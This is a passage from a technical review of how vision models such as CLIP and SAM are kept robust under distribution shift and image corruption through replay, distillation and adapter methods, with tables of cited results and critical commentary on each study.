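Some years are harder than others, so a lower score on old data is not by itself a sign of forgetting. Garg and colleagues therefore also subtracted each model's score on its current year from its scores on earlier years. The oracle did 2.2 points better on earlier years, so these seem to be slightly easier. The model trained only on new data did 8.7 points worse on them, which implies a loss of about 11 points from forgetting. The model with full replay did 2.2 points better on earlier years, like the oracle, and the model with patching did 4.9 points worse.

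Replaying a sample of the old data prevents most of this forgetting. Replaying equal amounts from each past year closed 71% of the gap to the oracle on past years, while using 3.5 times less old data than full replay in the final step. Huang and colleagues found that 2,000 old images improved the results even for MG-CLIP, which was designed to work without stored data.

None of the strategies improved accuracy on future years, which stayed between 40.9% and 41.8% in the billion-pair experiment. Even the oracle scored 13.3 points lower on later years than on its current year. Replay helps a model retain what it learned from past data, but the model must train on new data to become robust to the next year's images.

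Old data can also take up too much of the training. With equal amounts from every month, the newest of 114 months would make up less than 1% of the final update. Li and colleagues found that this hurt their language models on current text, and that reserving half of each update for the new month worked better. They compared this approach, combined with a falling learning rate, to a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years. It closed 99% of the gap to that series on past months and did better on current and future months, with 2.6 times less compute.

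How much forgetting matters depends on the subject. In the same experiments, replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, because much of the useful text was in the older snapshots. Replay worsened predictions for PyTorch, which was released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library.

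## Passing CLIP's robustness to another model by distillation

ZSCL and GIFT use distillation to stop CLIP from forgetting. Distillation can also pass CLIP's robustness to a different network, such as one small enough to run on a phone. Because CLIP's training pairs are not public, this student network often learns from ImageNet's photographs. It is unclear whether copying CLIP's outputs on photographs would help the student recognise paintings or sketches.

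### Distilling on photographs alone

Distilling CLIP into another model does teach that model something. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, distilled CLIP ViT-L/14 into four image classifiers. They trained each student to predict ImageNet's labels and to minimise the KL divergence between its class probabilities and CLIP's for the same photographs. The table gives each student's accuracy without and with the teacher.

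| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (teacher) | 79.9 | 87.7 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
| ViT-B | 79.9 → 78.6 | 39.5 → 51.5 | 29.2 → 34.7 | 19.0 → 16.0 |
| ViT-S | 77.8 → 79.3 | 36.9 → 45.9 | 25.3 → 30.6 | 11.9 → 18.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 77.8 | 36.1 → 47.0 | 24.1 → 32.3 | 0.0 → 7.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 66.5 → 74.5 | 32.4 → 41.2 | 21.0 → 28.5 | 3.0 → 3.6 |

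All four students improved by 9 to 12 points on ImageNet-R. ViT-B gives the clearest evidence of added robustness, because its accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, so better ImageNet accuracy cannot explain the gain. ResNet-34 gained almost as much on ImageNet as on ImageNet-R, which suggests that the teacher mostly made it a better classifier in general. ResNet-50 started at zero on ImageNet-A because the test consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to the network would raise its score.

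Distillation narrowed the gap between ViT-B and its teacher, CLIP, by only 25% on ImageNet-R and 17% on ImageNet-Sketch, and widened it on ImageNet-A. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distilling on clean images is inadequate, even with a robust teacher.

### Discrete Adversarial Distillation

Their remedy, Discrete Adversarial Distillation (DAD), adds altered photographs that are hard for CLIP. It makes them with VQGAN, an image generator whose encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors. VQGAN replaces each vector with an entry from a codebook of 16,384, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those entries. DAD passes a photograph through VQGAN, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases CLIP's error, and passes the result through VQGAN again. The second pass limits the change to patterns that the codebook can represent, which should make it more like a natural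 variation in appearance than ordinary adversarial noise is. DAD keeps the new picture only if CLIP still classifies it correctly.

Write x for the photograph, y for its label, x′ for the perturbed version and Q for the pass through VQGAN. Leaving out the weights, the loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}\big(f_S(x),y\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_T(Q(x'))\,\|\,f_S(Q(x'))\big)$$

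The first two terms are the same as in distillation on clean photographs. The third trains the student to match CLIP's predictions on the altered picture instead of the original label, because the alteration may have made that label wrong. DAD discards the pictures that CLIP misclassifies, so CLIP's top answer still matches the label, and CLIP adds information through the probabilities it gives to the other classes. If the alteration makes a crane look more like a heron, CLIP might give 0.6 for crane and 0.3 for heron, whereas the label would assign all the probability to crane.

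A comparison with ARD, an older method, supports this choice. ARD trains the student's output on the altered picture to match the teacher's output on the original photograph. With the same altered pictures, ARD reached 55.6% on ImageNet-R and DAD reached 65.1%.

The next table compares the ViT-B student with its baselines and its teacher. Pyramid AT and DAT are adversarial training methods that don't use a teacher. DAT also uses VQGAN, but it attacks the student instead of CLIP.

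| ViT-B training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 79.9 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| Pyramid AT | 81.7 | 47.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| DAT | 81.5 | 47.3 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| Distillation on clean images | 78.6 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 16.0 |
| DAD's images, no distillation | 80.2 | 51.7 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| DAD | 79.6 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (teacher) | 79.9 | 87.7 | 61.6 | 64.2 |

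DAD closes 53% of the gap to CLIP on ImageNet-R, 52% on ImageNet-Sketch and 28% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, distillation on clean photographs adds 12.0 points, training on altered images without distillation adds 12.2, and combining distillation with the altered images adds 25.6. On ImageNet-A, distillation lowers accuracy when the student trains only on clean photographs and raises it when the student also trains on the altered ones. Even without distillation, the altered images carry some of CLIP's influence, because DAD makes them by attacking CLIP.

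Extra images do not always improve the student's robustness. With clean photographs alone, the student scored 51.5% on ImageNet-R. Its score fell to 49.3% when Zhou and colleagues added photographs passed through VQGAN without the attack, and to 45.9% when they added images from Stable Diffusion.

DAD helped ResNet-50 much less. The model scored 51.6% on ImageNet-R, 35.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.7% on ImageNet-A, closing 30%, 31% and 12% of the gaps respectively. Most of that improvement came from clean distillation. The altered images added 4.6 points on ImageNet-R for ResNet-50, compared with 13.6 for ViT-B.

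The student's pretraining also matters. A ViT-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k reached 72.1% on ImageNet-R and 51.2% on ImageNet-Sketch with DAD. DAD does not protect against deliberate attacks, and its students scored 0.0% under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack.

### What the bound explains

Zhou and colleagues support their design with a bound on the error under shift. It uses the Wasserstein distance w, the least average distance one must move the examples of one distribution to turn it into another. For a training distribution P and a test distribution P′,

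$$r(P')\leq \hat r(P)+w(P',P)+\xi$$

Here r(P′) is the expected error on the test distribution, r̂(P) is the error on the training examples, and ξ is a correction that shrinks as the number of examples grows. When ξ is negligible, the error under shift is at most the training error plus the distance between the training and test distributions. For example, if the training error were 10% and the distance 0.3, the error on sketches would be at most 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the proof involves constants that the stated bound omits.

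The bound gives a reason to add altered images, because they can bring the training distribution closer to the test distribution. It is also consistent with DAD's gains, which are large on paintings and sketches but only 2.0 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the training images.

But the formula for the upper limit on error does not include the teacher's answers. Clean distillation raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 12 points without changing the training images or their distance from the test images. Replacing labels with CLIP's probabilities on the altered images also made a large difference, again without changing the images. The limit is compatible with both results but does not explain them. Together with the contribution of the altered images themselves, these two effects account for all of DAD's gain.

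Another theorem compares attacking a broadly trained teacher with attacking the student. It bounds how much the resulting training distributions can differ in their distance from the test images, but does not establish which is closer. In experiments without distillation, training on images made by attacking CLIP gave better results than DAT on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but worse results on ImageNet-A.

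### CLIP-KD and CLIP-RD

DAD's students can only classify images into ImageNet's classes. CLIP-KD instead produces a smaller CLIP with its own text encoder, which can accept new class names. It trains on images with captions and adds three losses to CLIP's usual contrastive loss. The first, feature distillation, penalises the squared distance between the student's and teacher's embeddings of the same image or text. The second contrasts the student's image embeddings with the teacher's text embeddings, and vice versa. The third uses the KL divergence to match the two models' image-text similarities across a batch, much as GIFT does.

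Chung, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-RD* that rotating all the student's image and text embeddings together leaves every similarity between them unchanged, so a loss that matches similarities does not penalise a student whose space is oriented differently from the teacher's. CLIP-RD therefore also compares the teacher's image embeddings with the student's text embeddings, and the teacher's text embeddings with the student's image embeddings, and pulls the two sets of similarities together. A further loss compares teacher and student within each modality, images with images and texts with texts. The rotation argument applies only to the similarity loss, however, and CLIP-KD's feature distillation already penalises a rotated student.

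Chung and colleagues distilled a ViT-L/14 teacher into a ViT-B/16 student on about 9.4 million image-caption pairs:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 72.8 | 65.5 | 84.7 | 59.6 |
| Student without teacher | 35.5 | 31.1 | 46.8 | 24.5 |
| CLIP-KD | 55.4 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 43.5 |
| CLIP-RD | 57.2 | 49.4 | 71.8 | 44.8 |
| Gap closed by CLIP-RD | 58% | 53% | 66% | 58% |

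CLIP-RD improves on CLIP-KD by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the shifted sets and by 1.8 points on ImageNet. That looks like a gain in general accuracy, with little sign of extra robustness. The student is closer to its teacher on ImageNet-R than DAD's was, but this is a different kind of test because the captioned images come from the web and probably include some artwork. When both were trained without a teacher, the student scored higher on ImageNet-R than DAD's ViT-B, despite being far less accurate on ImageNet.

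On ImageNet-C, CLIP-RD made fewer errors than CLIP-KD across the corruption categories. Chung and colleagues report these results only relative to CLIP-KD, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's resistance to corruption the student acquired.

The gains from the new losses also overlap. With a smaller student, CLIP-KD scored 41.3% on ImageNet. Adding either loss raised this to about 42%, and adding both raised it to 42.1%. Elaborate losses have also done poorly under shift in other networks. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 and tested it on five datasets with changes of style or misleading cues. The student averaged 56.3% with plain distillation and 53.8% without a teacher, while the teacher averaged 57.8%. None of 15 more complex methods had a higher average than plain distillation.

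### How student size limits the transfer

Smaller students gain much less from the same teacher. In Chung and colleagues' experiments with a ViT-B/16 teacher, a student with a ResNet-50 image encoder closed 66% of the gap on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-18 closed 26%, and a ViT-T, with under 6 million parameters in its image encoder, closed 32%. The shares on ImageNet were similar, so the two smaller students fell short on both photographs and renditions.

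A smaller network usually also does less computation. *Recursive CLIP* (Mazurek, Presta and Byra, 2026) reduced the image encoder from 86 million parameters to 8 million while keeping the amount of computation the same, by replacing its twelve blocks of layers with one block applied twelve times. Trained with CLIP-KD's losses on a small captioned dataset, the full student scored 37.3% on ImageNet and 46.9% on ImageNet-R, and the shrunken one scored 30.3% and 33.2%. Having fewer parameters thus lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet's photographs and 13.7 points on ImageNet-R's renditions. These are single runs, but the difference is large.

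The student's capacity also affects which loss works. When Mazurek and colleagues matched the student's intermediate layers to the teacher's, the full student reached 47.5% on ImageNet-R, higher than with any other loss they tried. The shrunken student, whose single block had to imitate twelve different ones, reached only 17.0%.

DAD's altered images can exceed a small student's capacity. After distillation on clean images, ResNet-34 scored 74.5% on ImageNet and 41.2% on ImageNet-R. With DAD, its ImageNet-R score rose 4.8 points to 46.0%, but its ImageNet score fell 10.9 points to 63.6%, below the 66.5% it reached without a teacher.

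A student as large as its teacher can perform nearly as well. Mazurek and colleagues distilled one ViT-B/16 into another on nearly 14 million captioned images, and the student scored within 4 points of the teacher on ImageNet and its shifted versions. It fell further behind on some subjects that require fine distinctions. With a simpler prompt, the student's accuracy on flowers was 66.1%, compared with 79.1% for the teacher, perhaps because the training images included too few of the species.

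### Narrow images and inherited errors

Training on only a few subjects makes this problem much worse. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability*, distilled CLIP ViT-L/14 into a ResNet-18 on six fairly small datasets of subjects such as birds, cars and flowers. They trained the student on some of the classes in each dataset and tested it on all of them. With their best combination of losses, the student averaged 68.7% on the classes it had seen and 21.7% on the others, while CLIP scored 76.4% and 79.1%. On flowers, the student beat CLIP by 8 points on familiar species but recognised only 14.6% of pictures of unfamiliar ones. More detailed class descriptions from ChatGPT raised the average on unseen classes by only about 2 points.

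When Li and colleagues trained the student on food photographs to minimise the squared distance between its embeddings and CLIP's, the two remained 28 degrees apart on average. A ResNet-50 student came no closer, even when its CLIP teacher had the same architecture. A contrastive loss instead requires the student's embedding of a cheesecake picture to be closer to CLIP's embedding of that picture than to CLIP's embedding of, say, a pizza. Combined with the classification loss, it raised accuracy on unseen foods to 30.5%, from 19.0% with squared distance, although the angle grew to 69 degrees. For new classes, preserving which pictures resemble each other seems to matter more than copying the exact embeddings.

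A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests uses coloured digits in two classes. In training, the colour usually indicates the correct class, and in the test it usually indicates the wrong one. The teacher scored 11.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to classify by colour. A student trained by plain distillation scored 12.9%, and none of the other methods did appreciably better.

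CLIP's weakness on corrupted images also passes to its students. Zhou and colleagues measured errors on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, so lower scores are better. CLIP scored 60.2. Distilling it into ViT-B on clean photographs worsened ViT-B's score from 54.5 to 61.5. The other three students started with higher scores than CLIP's, and all improved. DAD brought ViT-B to 53.2, well behind the 44.7 that DAT reached without a teacher.

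Leaving out images that the teacher gets wrong is a partial remedy, because it removes bad examples without supplying the knowledge that the teacher lacks. DAD does this with its altered images, and Li and colleagues do it in one of their losses. The labels and the student's own architecture can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. In one of Chung and colleagues' experiments, the teacher scored 46.8% on ImageNet-R, while a Swin-T student's score rose from 43.8% to 51.3%.

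A larger teacher does not always produce a better student. Zhang and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 teacher with a larger network that was less than a percentage point more accurate on a dataset of four image styles, and the student's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.8%. Zhou and colleagues saw a large benefit from changing teachers, but their teachers differed much more in robustness. Using DAD, their ViT-B student reached 48.7% on ImageNet-R when taught by CLIP ResNet-101 and 65.1% when taught by CLIP ViT-L/14.

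### A small model that teaches a large one

A teacher can be smaller than its student if it only has to be better on particular images. In *Efficiently Robustify Pre-Trained Models*, Jain, Behl and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on heavily distorted photographs and used it to teach the much larger CLIP ViT-L/14, retraining only the last few layers of CLIP. The ViT-B/16 was the teacher for distorted images, and a frozen copy of the original CLIP was the teacher for clean ones.

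The large model has one head for clean images, one for distorted images and a third trained on both. To choose between the first two, it runs each several times with some units randomly switched off, favouring a head whose answers vary little and agree with the third head's. All scores below, including those on ImageNet-C, are accuracies.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
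|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.4 | 52.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.9 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 62.9 |
| Small teacher only, one head | 85.1 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 |
| Full method | 85.4 | 89.9 | 80.9 | 64.9 |

On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the full method recovers 111%, 131% and 151% of the performance lost to fine-tuning. WiSE-FT recovers 113%, 129% and 127%, so the full method's clearest advantage is on corrupted images, which the small teacher was specially trained to handle. The full method also took about a fifth of WiSE-FT's training time per image.

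The small network is very unlikely to have taught CLIP to recognise paintings, since even a large vision model without CLIP's text training scored only 49.4% on ImageNet-R in the same study. The frozen layers and the copy of the original CLIP are more likely to have preserved that ability. For corrupted images, Jain and colleagues ran a closer comparison on four smaller CLIP models, retraining the same share of layers on the same distorted photographs but without the teacher or the extra heads. The full method scored at least 2.5 points higher on ImageNet-C. The comparison removed the teacher and the heads together, so it doesn't show how much of that gain came from the teacher.

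## Training SAM and CLIP to withstand blur, noise and compression

A blurred photograph shows the same objects as the sharp one, so a model's output on the sharp photograph is a natural target for training it on the blurred one. Several methods for SAM and CLIP use this kind of distillation. How much they can help depends on how much the models' performance drops on degraded images.

Any single corruption lowers SAM's accuracy fairly little. In *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to 11,186 photographs from SAM's own training collection and prompted SAM with one click per photograph. SAM's mIoU was 95.4% on the clean photographs, and most corruptions lowered it by less than 12% at the highest severity. Blur did the most damage, especially zoom blur, which imitates a lens zooming during the exposure. Fog and pixelation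 had little effect. Adversarial perturbations were far more harmful. Changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 lowered pixel accuracy from 97.6% to about 68%.

These scores are higher than a user would see, because Huang and colleagues used the true mask to pick the best of SAM's masks for each click. Their mIoU also averages the object's IoU with that of the background, which is usually large and easy to segment.

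Real pictures often suffer several kinds of damage at once, which reduces accuracy much more than one kind alone. In *Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly combined blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression at three levels of severity. On ECSSD, a set of 1,000 photographs of prominent objects, SAM's IoU was 82.0% on the clear images and 67.6%, 60.8% and 52.5% at the three levels of damage.

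### How RobustSAM learns from clean images

Fine-tuning SAM on damaged images can make it worse at segmenting them. Chen, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *RobustSAM*, fine-tuned SAM this way and tested it on driving scenes in bad weather and photographs taken in low light. With click prompts, SAM's IoU on these images was 30.6% before fine-tuning, 24.8% after fine-tuning the mask decoder, and 18.7% after fine-tuning the whole model.

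RobustSAM freezes all of SAM's original parts and trains only small added modules. During training, a program damages a clear photograph in one of 15 ways, or sometimes leaves it unchanged so that the model also trains on clear images. The original SAM processes the clear version, and RobustSAM processes the damaged one. RobustSAM's frozen encoder and decoder compute features as usual, and the added modules are trained to remove the effects of the damage from those features.

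The module uses instance normalisation, which subtracts the mean from an image's feature values and divides by their spread. Suppose a feature has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three places in a clear image, and fog halves them to 1, 2 and 3. Both sets normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which removes the effect of the fog. This also removes real differences in contrast, so the module normalises the features in a second way that preserves more detail, and learns how to weigh the two results. It then applies a Fourier transform, which splits the features into patterns of different fineness, and adjusts the strength of each pattern but not its position. This suits degradations such as blur, which weakens fine patterns but mostly leaves them in place.

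Training compares the cleaned features with those that the original SAM computes from the clear photograph:

$$L=\|\hat F_1-F_1\|_2+\|\hat F_2-F_2\|_2+\lambda_1\|\hat T-T\|_2+\lambda_2L_{\text{seg}}$$

F₁ stands for features from the image encoder and F₂ for features from the mask decoder. T is the output token, a vector that the decoder turns into a small classifier that picks out the object's pixels. A hat marks RobustSAM's version, computed from the damaged photograph. The first three terms are the consistency losses, which amount to self-distillation in which the teacher is given a better image than the student. The last term compares the predicted mask with the true one, so the student can also outperform the teacher.

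The table gives IoU in per cent. For the share of loss recovered, SAM's score on clear images is the reference and its score on damaged images is the baseline, because this comparison includes no naive training. The unseen sets, none of which were used in training, contain images of dolphins, street traffic and a thousand varied classes.

| Test images | SAM, clear | SAM, damaged | RobustSAM, damaged | RobustSAM, clear | Share recovered |
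|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen sets | 82.95 | 79.81 | 81.95 | 85.29 | 68% |
| MSRA10K | 84.02 | 81.94 | 86.09 | 87.26 | 200% |
| LVIS | 74.15 | 73.41 | 75.06 | 75.92 | 223% |

RobustSAM recovers 68% of the points that SAM loses to image damage on the unseen sets, but it improves slightly more on clear images. Damage lowers SAM's score on these sets by 3.1 points and RobustSAM's by 3.3, so most of the gain seems to come from better segmentation in general. The gap between clear and damaged images shrank only on MSRA10K, whose training images RobustSAM had used. The share recovered on LVIS means little because SAM had lost less than a point there.

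RobustSAM looks better when compared with naive fine-tuning. On the driving and low-light images, it reaches 37.2%, recovering 156% of what SAM loses under full fine-tuning and so scoring above the original SAM. On damaged images of everyday scenes from COCO, full fine-tuning lowers average precision from 50.0% to 13.2%, while RobustSAM reaches 51.3%, a recovery of 103%. Repairing the image before passing it to SAM was less effective. On the damaged unseen sets, none of the restoration networks that Chen and colleagues tried raised SAM's IoU by more than about 0.1 points, and most lowered it. Such networks usually learn to make pictures look better to people, which does not necessarily help SAM.

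The paper reports that RobustSAM has an average IoU of 37.2% and an average Dice, another measure of overlap, of 89.3% on the driving and low-light images. One of these scores must be wrong. For a single mask, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an average IoU of 37.2% allows an average Dice of at most 54.2%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from distillation, because Chen and colleagues give no segmentation scores for training without the consistency losses. They add the modules one at a time, and each raises the score. In their plots, the features cluster more by type of damage without those losses.

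Guo and colleagues give RobustSAM a harder test, using mixtures of damage it never trained on. On ECSSD, it recovers 60% of what SAM loses to the damage at the mildest level, 54% at the middle one and 44% at the most severe. They also contradict Chen and colleagues on fine-tuning. When they trained SAM's decoder on their own damaged images, its IoU rose from 52.5% to 67.3% at the most severe level and from 82.0% to 86.5% on the clear photographs. The decoder had the advantage of training on the same kinds of damage it was tested on, but its improvement on clear images shows that fine-tuning does not always harm SAM. The two teams used different training data and test images, and probably different training settings.

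### Pulling CLIP's embeddings together

For CLIP, Liu and colleagues use the two-part loss described at the start. For a clean photograph x and its perturbed version P(x), it is

$$L=-\cos\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(P(x))\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f_{\text{old}}(x),f_\theta(x)\big)$$

A model trained on the first term alone can succeed by giving every image the same embedding. The clean and perturbed versions then always agree, but the embeddings carry no information. Something close to this seems to happen when λ is zero.

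Liu and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, without labels, using JPEG compression as the only perturbation. To measure how much compression changes a photograph's embedding, they compressed the photograph by different amounts and found the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. The radius is 0 if the embedding doesn't change and 1 in the worst case.

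| Weight λ | Radius under JPEG | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.084 | 68.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3 |

With λ = 1, the radius shrinks by a bit more than a quarter, and accuracy on clean images falls by 0.4 points. The paper doesn't report the trained model's accuracy on compressed images, so the benefit can only be estimated. JPEG compression lowered the original CLIP's accuracy by 3.3 points, and accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. If the same relation held after training, the model would gain about 0.9 points on compressed images. That gain is small, although the method needs no labels and the compression was moderate.

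Liu and colleagues did not test whether training on JPEG compression helps against other perturbations. This is a serious gap, since several of them reduced the original CLIP's accuracy much more than JPEG compression did. Apart from glass blur, the largest drops came from defocus blur (8.3 points) and frost (7.0 points).

Results on SAM suggest that protection against some kinds of damage can transfer to others, but not reliably. As described above, RobustSAM helped on Guo and colleagues' unfamiliar mixtures. Guo and colleagues' method, GleSAM++, also helped with RobustSAM's 15 kinds of damage, raising SAM's IoU from 79.4% to 86.1% on ECSSD but only from 65.9% to 66.8% on COCO. But both methods trained on several kinds of damage, and a model trained on only one is less likely to generalise.

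### Unfamiliar content: WESAM and SlotSAM

Sharp images can also be difficult for SAM to segment, for example when an insect matches the bark behind it or a polyp has no clear edge. In these cases, no better version of the same image exists to give a teacher model.

WESAM adapts SAM to new kinds of image using weak labels, such as boxes, clicks or rough outlines, instead of exact masks. *Bootstrap Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift via Object-Centric Learning* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as training SAM through LoRA while keeping a frozen copy of the original as an anchor. Without the anchor, the model would learn largely from its own predictions. If it mistook a shadow for part of a polyp, training on that mask would make the mistake more likely next time, and errors would build up. Penalising disagreement with the original SAM's masks limits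 this, though too strong an anchor would also preserve the original's mistakes.

SlotSAM, Tang and colleagues' own method, uses similar training with an anchor, a teacher and a student. The anchor stays fixed early in training, but later SlotSAM copies the newly trained weights into it whenever mIoU on a validation set improves. SlotSAM also compresses the encoder's features into a few vectors called slots and trains a small network to rebuild the features from them. Because there are few slots, each tends to represent one object. SlotSAM combines the slots into an extra token for SAM's mask decoder, to give the decoder information about whole objects.

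The table gives mIoU with box prompts. The shares measure how far each method moves from the original SAM towards a SAM fine-tuned with exact masks.

| Images | SAM | WESAM | SlotSAM | Exact masks | Share, WESAM | Share, SlotSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 74.3 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 42% | 69% |
| Polyps (kvasir-SEG) | 81.6 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 90% | 197% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 66.7 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 89% | 107% |
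| Camouflage (CAMO) | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 79.2 | 65% | 74% |
| Camouflage (COD10K) | 66.3 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 48% | 72% |
| Objects for robots (OCID) | 86.4 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 36% | 44% |

On a seventh dataset, Pascal VOC, SAM's scores with box and click prompts are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

WESAM closes most of the gap on medical images, and SlotSAM beats it on every set. SlotSAM also exceeds training with exact masks on two sets, but all scores except SlotSAM's come from the WESAM paper, so the exact-mask scores may reflect different settings. SlotSAM also has the advantage of using some exact masks, because it decides when to update its anchor by computing mIoU on a validation set.

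Tang and colleagues do not test either method without the anchor, so their results don't show how much it contributes. Adaptation can also make SAM worse. With click prompts on COCO, the original SAM scored 55.1%, and another adaptation method, DePT, lowered this to 37.4%. WESAM and SlotSAM raised it to 60.5% and 61.0%. The researchers do not report whether a SAM adapted to polyps or camouflage still works on other images, so the results show gains on new data but not whether the model retains its earlier abilities.

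Training SAM 2, Meta's successor to SAM for images and video, on a single unrelated dataset can help it across many kinds of image. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) trained SAM 2's decoder on a video dataset and tested it on 23 other datasets, ranging from underwater rubbish to aerial views of buildings. The score is the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy. The original SAM 2 scored 67.7, ordinary fine-tuning of the decoder raised this to 79.7, and the full method, RUAC, reached 81.6, so ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 86% of the gain.

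RUAC adds two networks that make the training images harder to segment. One changes the colours and contrast of each object, and the other slightly bends the image together with its true mask. Both are trained to increase the segmentation model's errors. With the same uncertainty-estimating decoder, the average score rose from 79.9 without any perturbation to 81.6 with the two networks, and random noise gave about half that gain (80.8). The more distinctive benefit is a better map of where the model is likely to be wrong. On a measure where random uncertainty scores about 50, RUAC reached 63.7, compared with 55.4 for the same decoder without perturbations.

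On NDISPark, a set of car-park photographs, the score rose from 40.7 to 86.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated videos. Every test used three clicks per object, and the training may mainly have taught the decoder which object those clicks referred to, so the large gain may have little to do with handling unfamiliar images.

### SAM 3 under severe corruption

SAM 3 accepts a noun phrase as a prompt, so it can compete directly with CLIP at labelling images pixel by pixel. In *ActiveSAM*, Tran and Shen (2026) compare methods on a task in which the user supplies a list of class names and every pixel must get one of them. Their own method, ActiveSAM, leaves SAM 3's weights unchanged. It first uses a small version of the image to find which classes are probably present, then computes detailed masks only for those. A cyclist's pixels may score highly for both "rider" and "person", so ActiveSAM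 resolves such overlaps by comparing the whole pattern of scores with patterns it has collected for each class from unlabelled images.

Tran and Shen tested four corruptions from ImageNet-C at severity 5, the highest level. The table gives the average mIoU over six datasets and, in brackets, the percentage of the clean score that remains. SegEarth-OV3 also uses a frozen SAM 3. CorrCLIP and RF-CLIP adapt CLIP to the task without training.

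| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | JPEG | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveSAM | 65.8 | 48.5 (74%) | 54.5 (83%) | 58.2 (88%) | 62.6 (95%) |
| SegEarth-OV3 | 63.3 | 44.9 (71%) | 52.9 (83%) | 56.3 (89%) | 60.7 (96%) |
| CorrCLIP | 54.8 | 16.0 (29%) | 35.2 (64%) | 43.6 (79%) | 42.6 (78%) |
| RF-CLIP | 47.3 | 18.3 (39%) | 34.5 (73%) | 35.2 (75%) | 37.4 (79%) |

The SAM 3 methods are more accurate on clean images and keep more of their accuracy under every corruption. The difference is largest for noise, which lowers ActiveSAM's score by about 17 points and CorrCLIP's by about 39. ActiveSAM adds little robustness of its own. It leads SegEarth-OV3 by 2.5 points on clean images and by 1.6 to 3.6 points on corrupted ones, and the two keep almost the same percentage of their clean scores under every corruption except noise. The robustness more likely comes from SAM 3, which both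 methods build on, although the table doesn't include results for SAM 3 alone.

CorrCLIP uses features from SAM 2 and another vision model to decide which parts of an image belong together, but it still loses more than two thirds of its score under noise. This suggests that good outlines aren't enough to protect against noise. The weak point may be CLIP's recognition of what the parts are. Comparing CLIP with SAM 3 is somewhat unfair to CLIP, however, because only SAM 3 was built to outline objects.

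### A better base model or a repair

Guo and colleagues' experiments allow the most direct comparison between repairing SAM and replacing it. Their method, GleSAM++, treats the features of a damaged image as a noisy version of the clean ones and removes the noise with a network taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A small module estimates how damaged the image is and sets the strength of the denoising accordingly. As with RobustSAM, training pulls the denoised features towards those of the clear image. The decoder then trains on the repaired features. GleSAM2++ applies the same method to SAM 2.

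These are the IoU scores at the most severe level of damage, with three clicks per object:

| Model | ThinObject-5K | LVIS | ECSSD | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 63.3 | 40.6 | 52.5 | 40.9 |
| RobustSAM | 69.5 | 45.5 | 65.5 | 45.6 |
| SAM 2, unrepaired | 73.3 | 52.0 | 65.7 | 51.9 |
| GleSAM++ | 77.0 | 55.3 | 74.1 | 56.9 |
| GleSAM2++ | 77.6 | 58.4 | 70.5 | 59.5 |

Replacing SAM with SAM 2 works at least as well as using RobustSAM on all four datasets, and also at the two milder levels of damage. With the kinds of damage it was trained on, RobustSAM does better than SAM 2 on ECSSD, scoring 85.8% against 82.5%. On COCO, with that same damage, RobustSAM scores 62.4%, below the original SAM's 65.9%. Chen and colleagues had found that RobustSAM gave a small gain on COCO, but they used box prompts.

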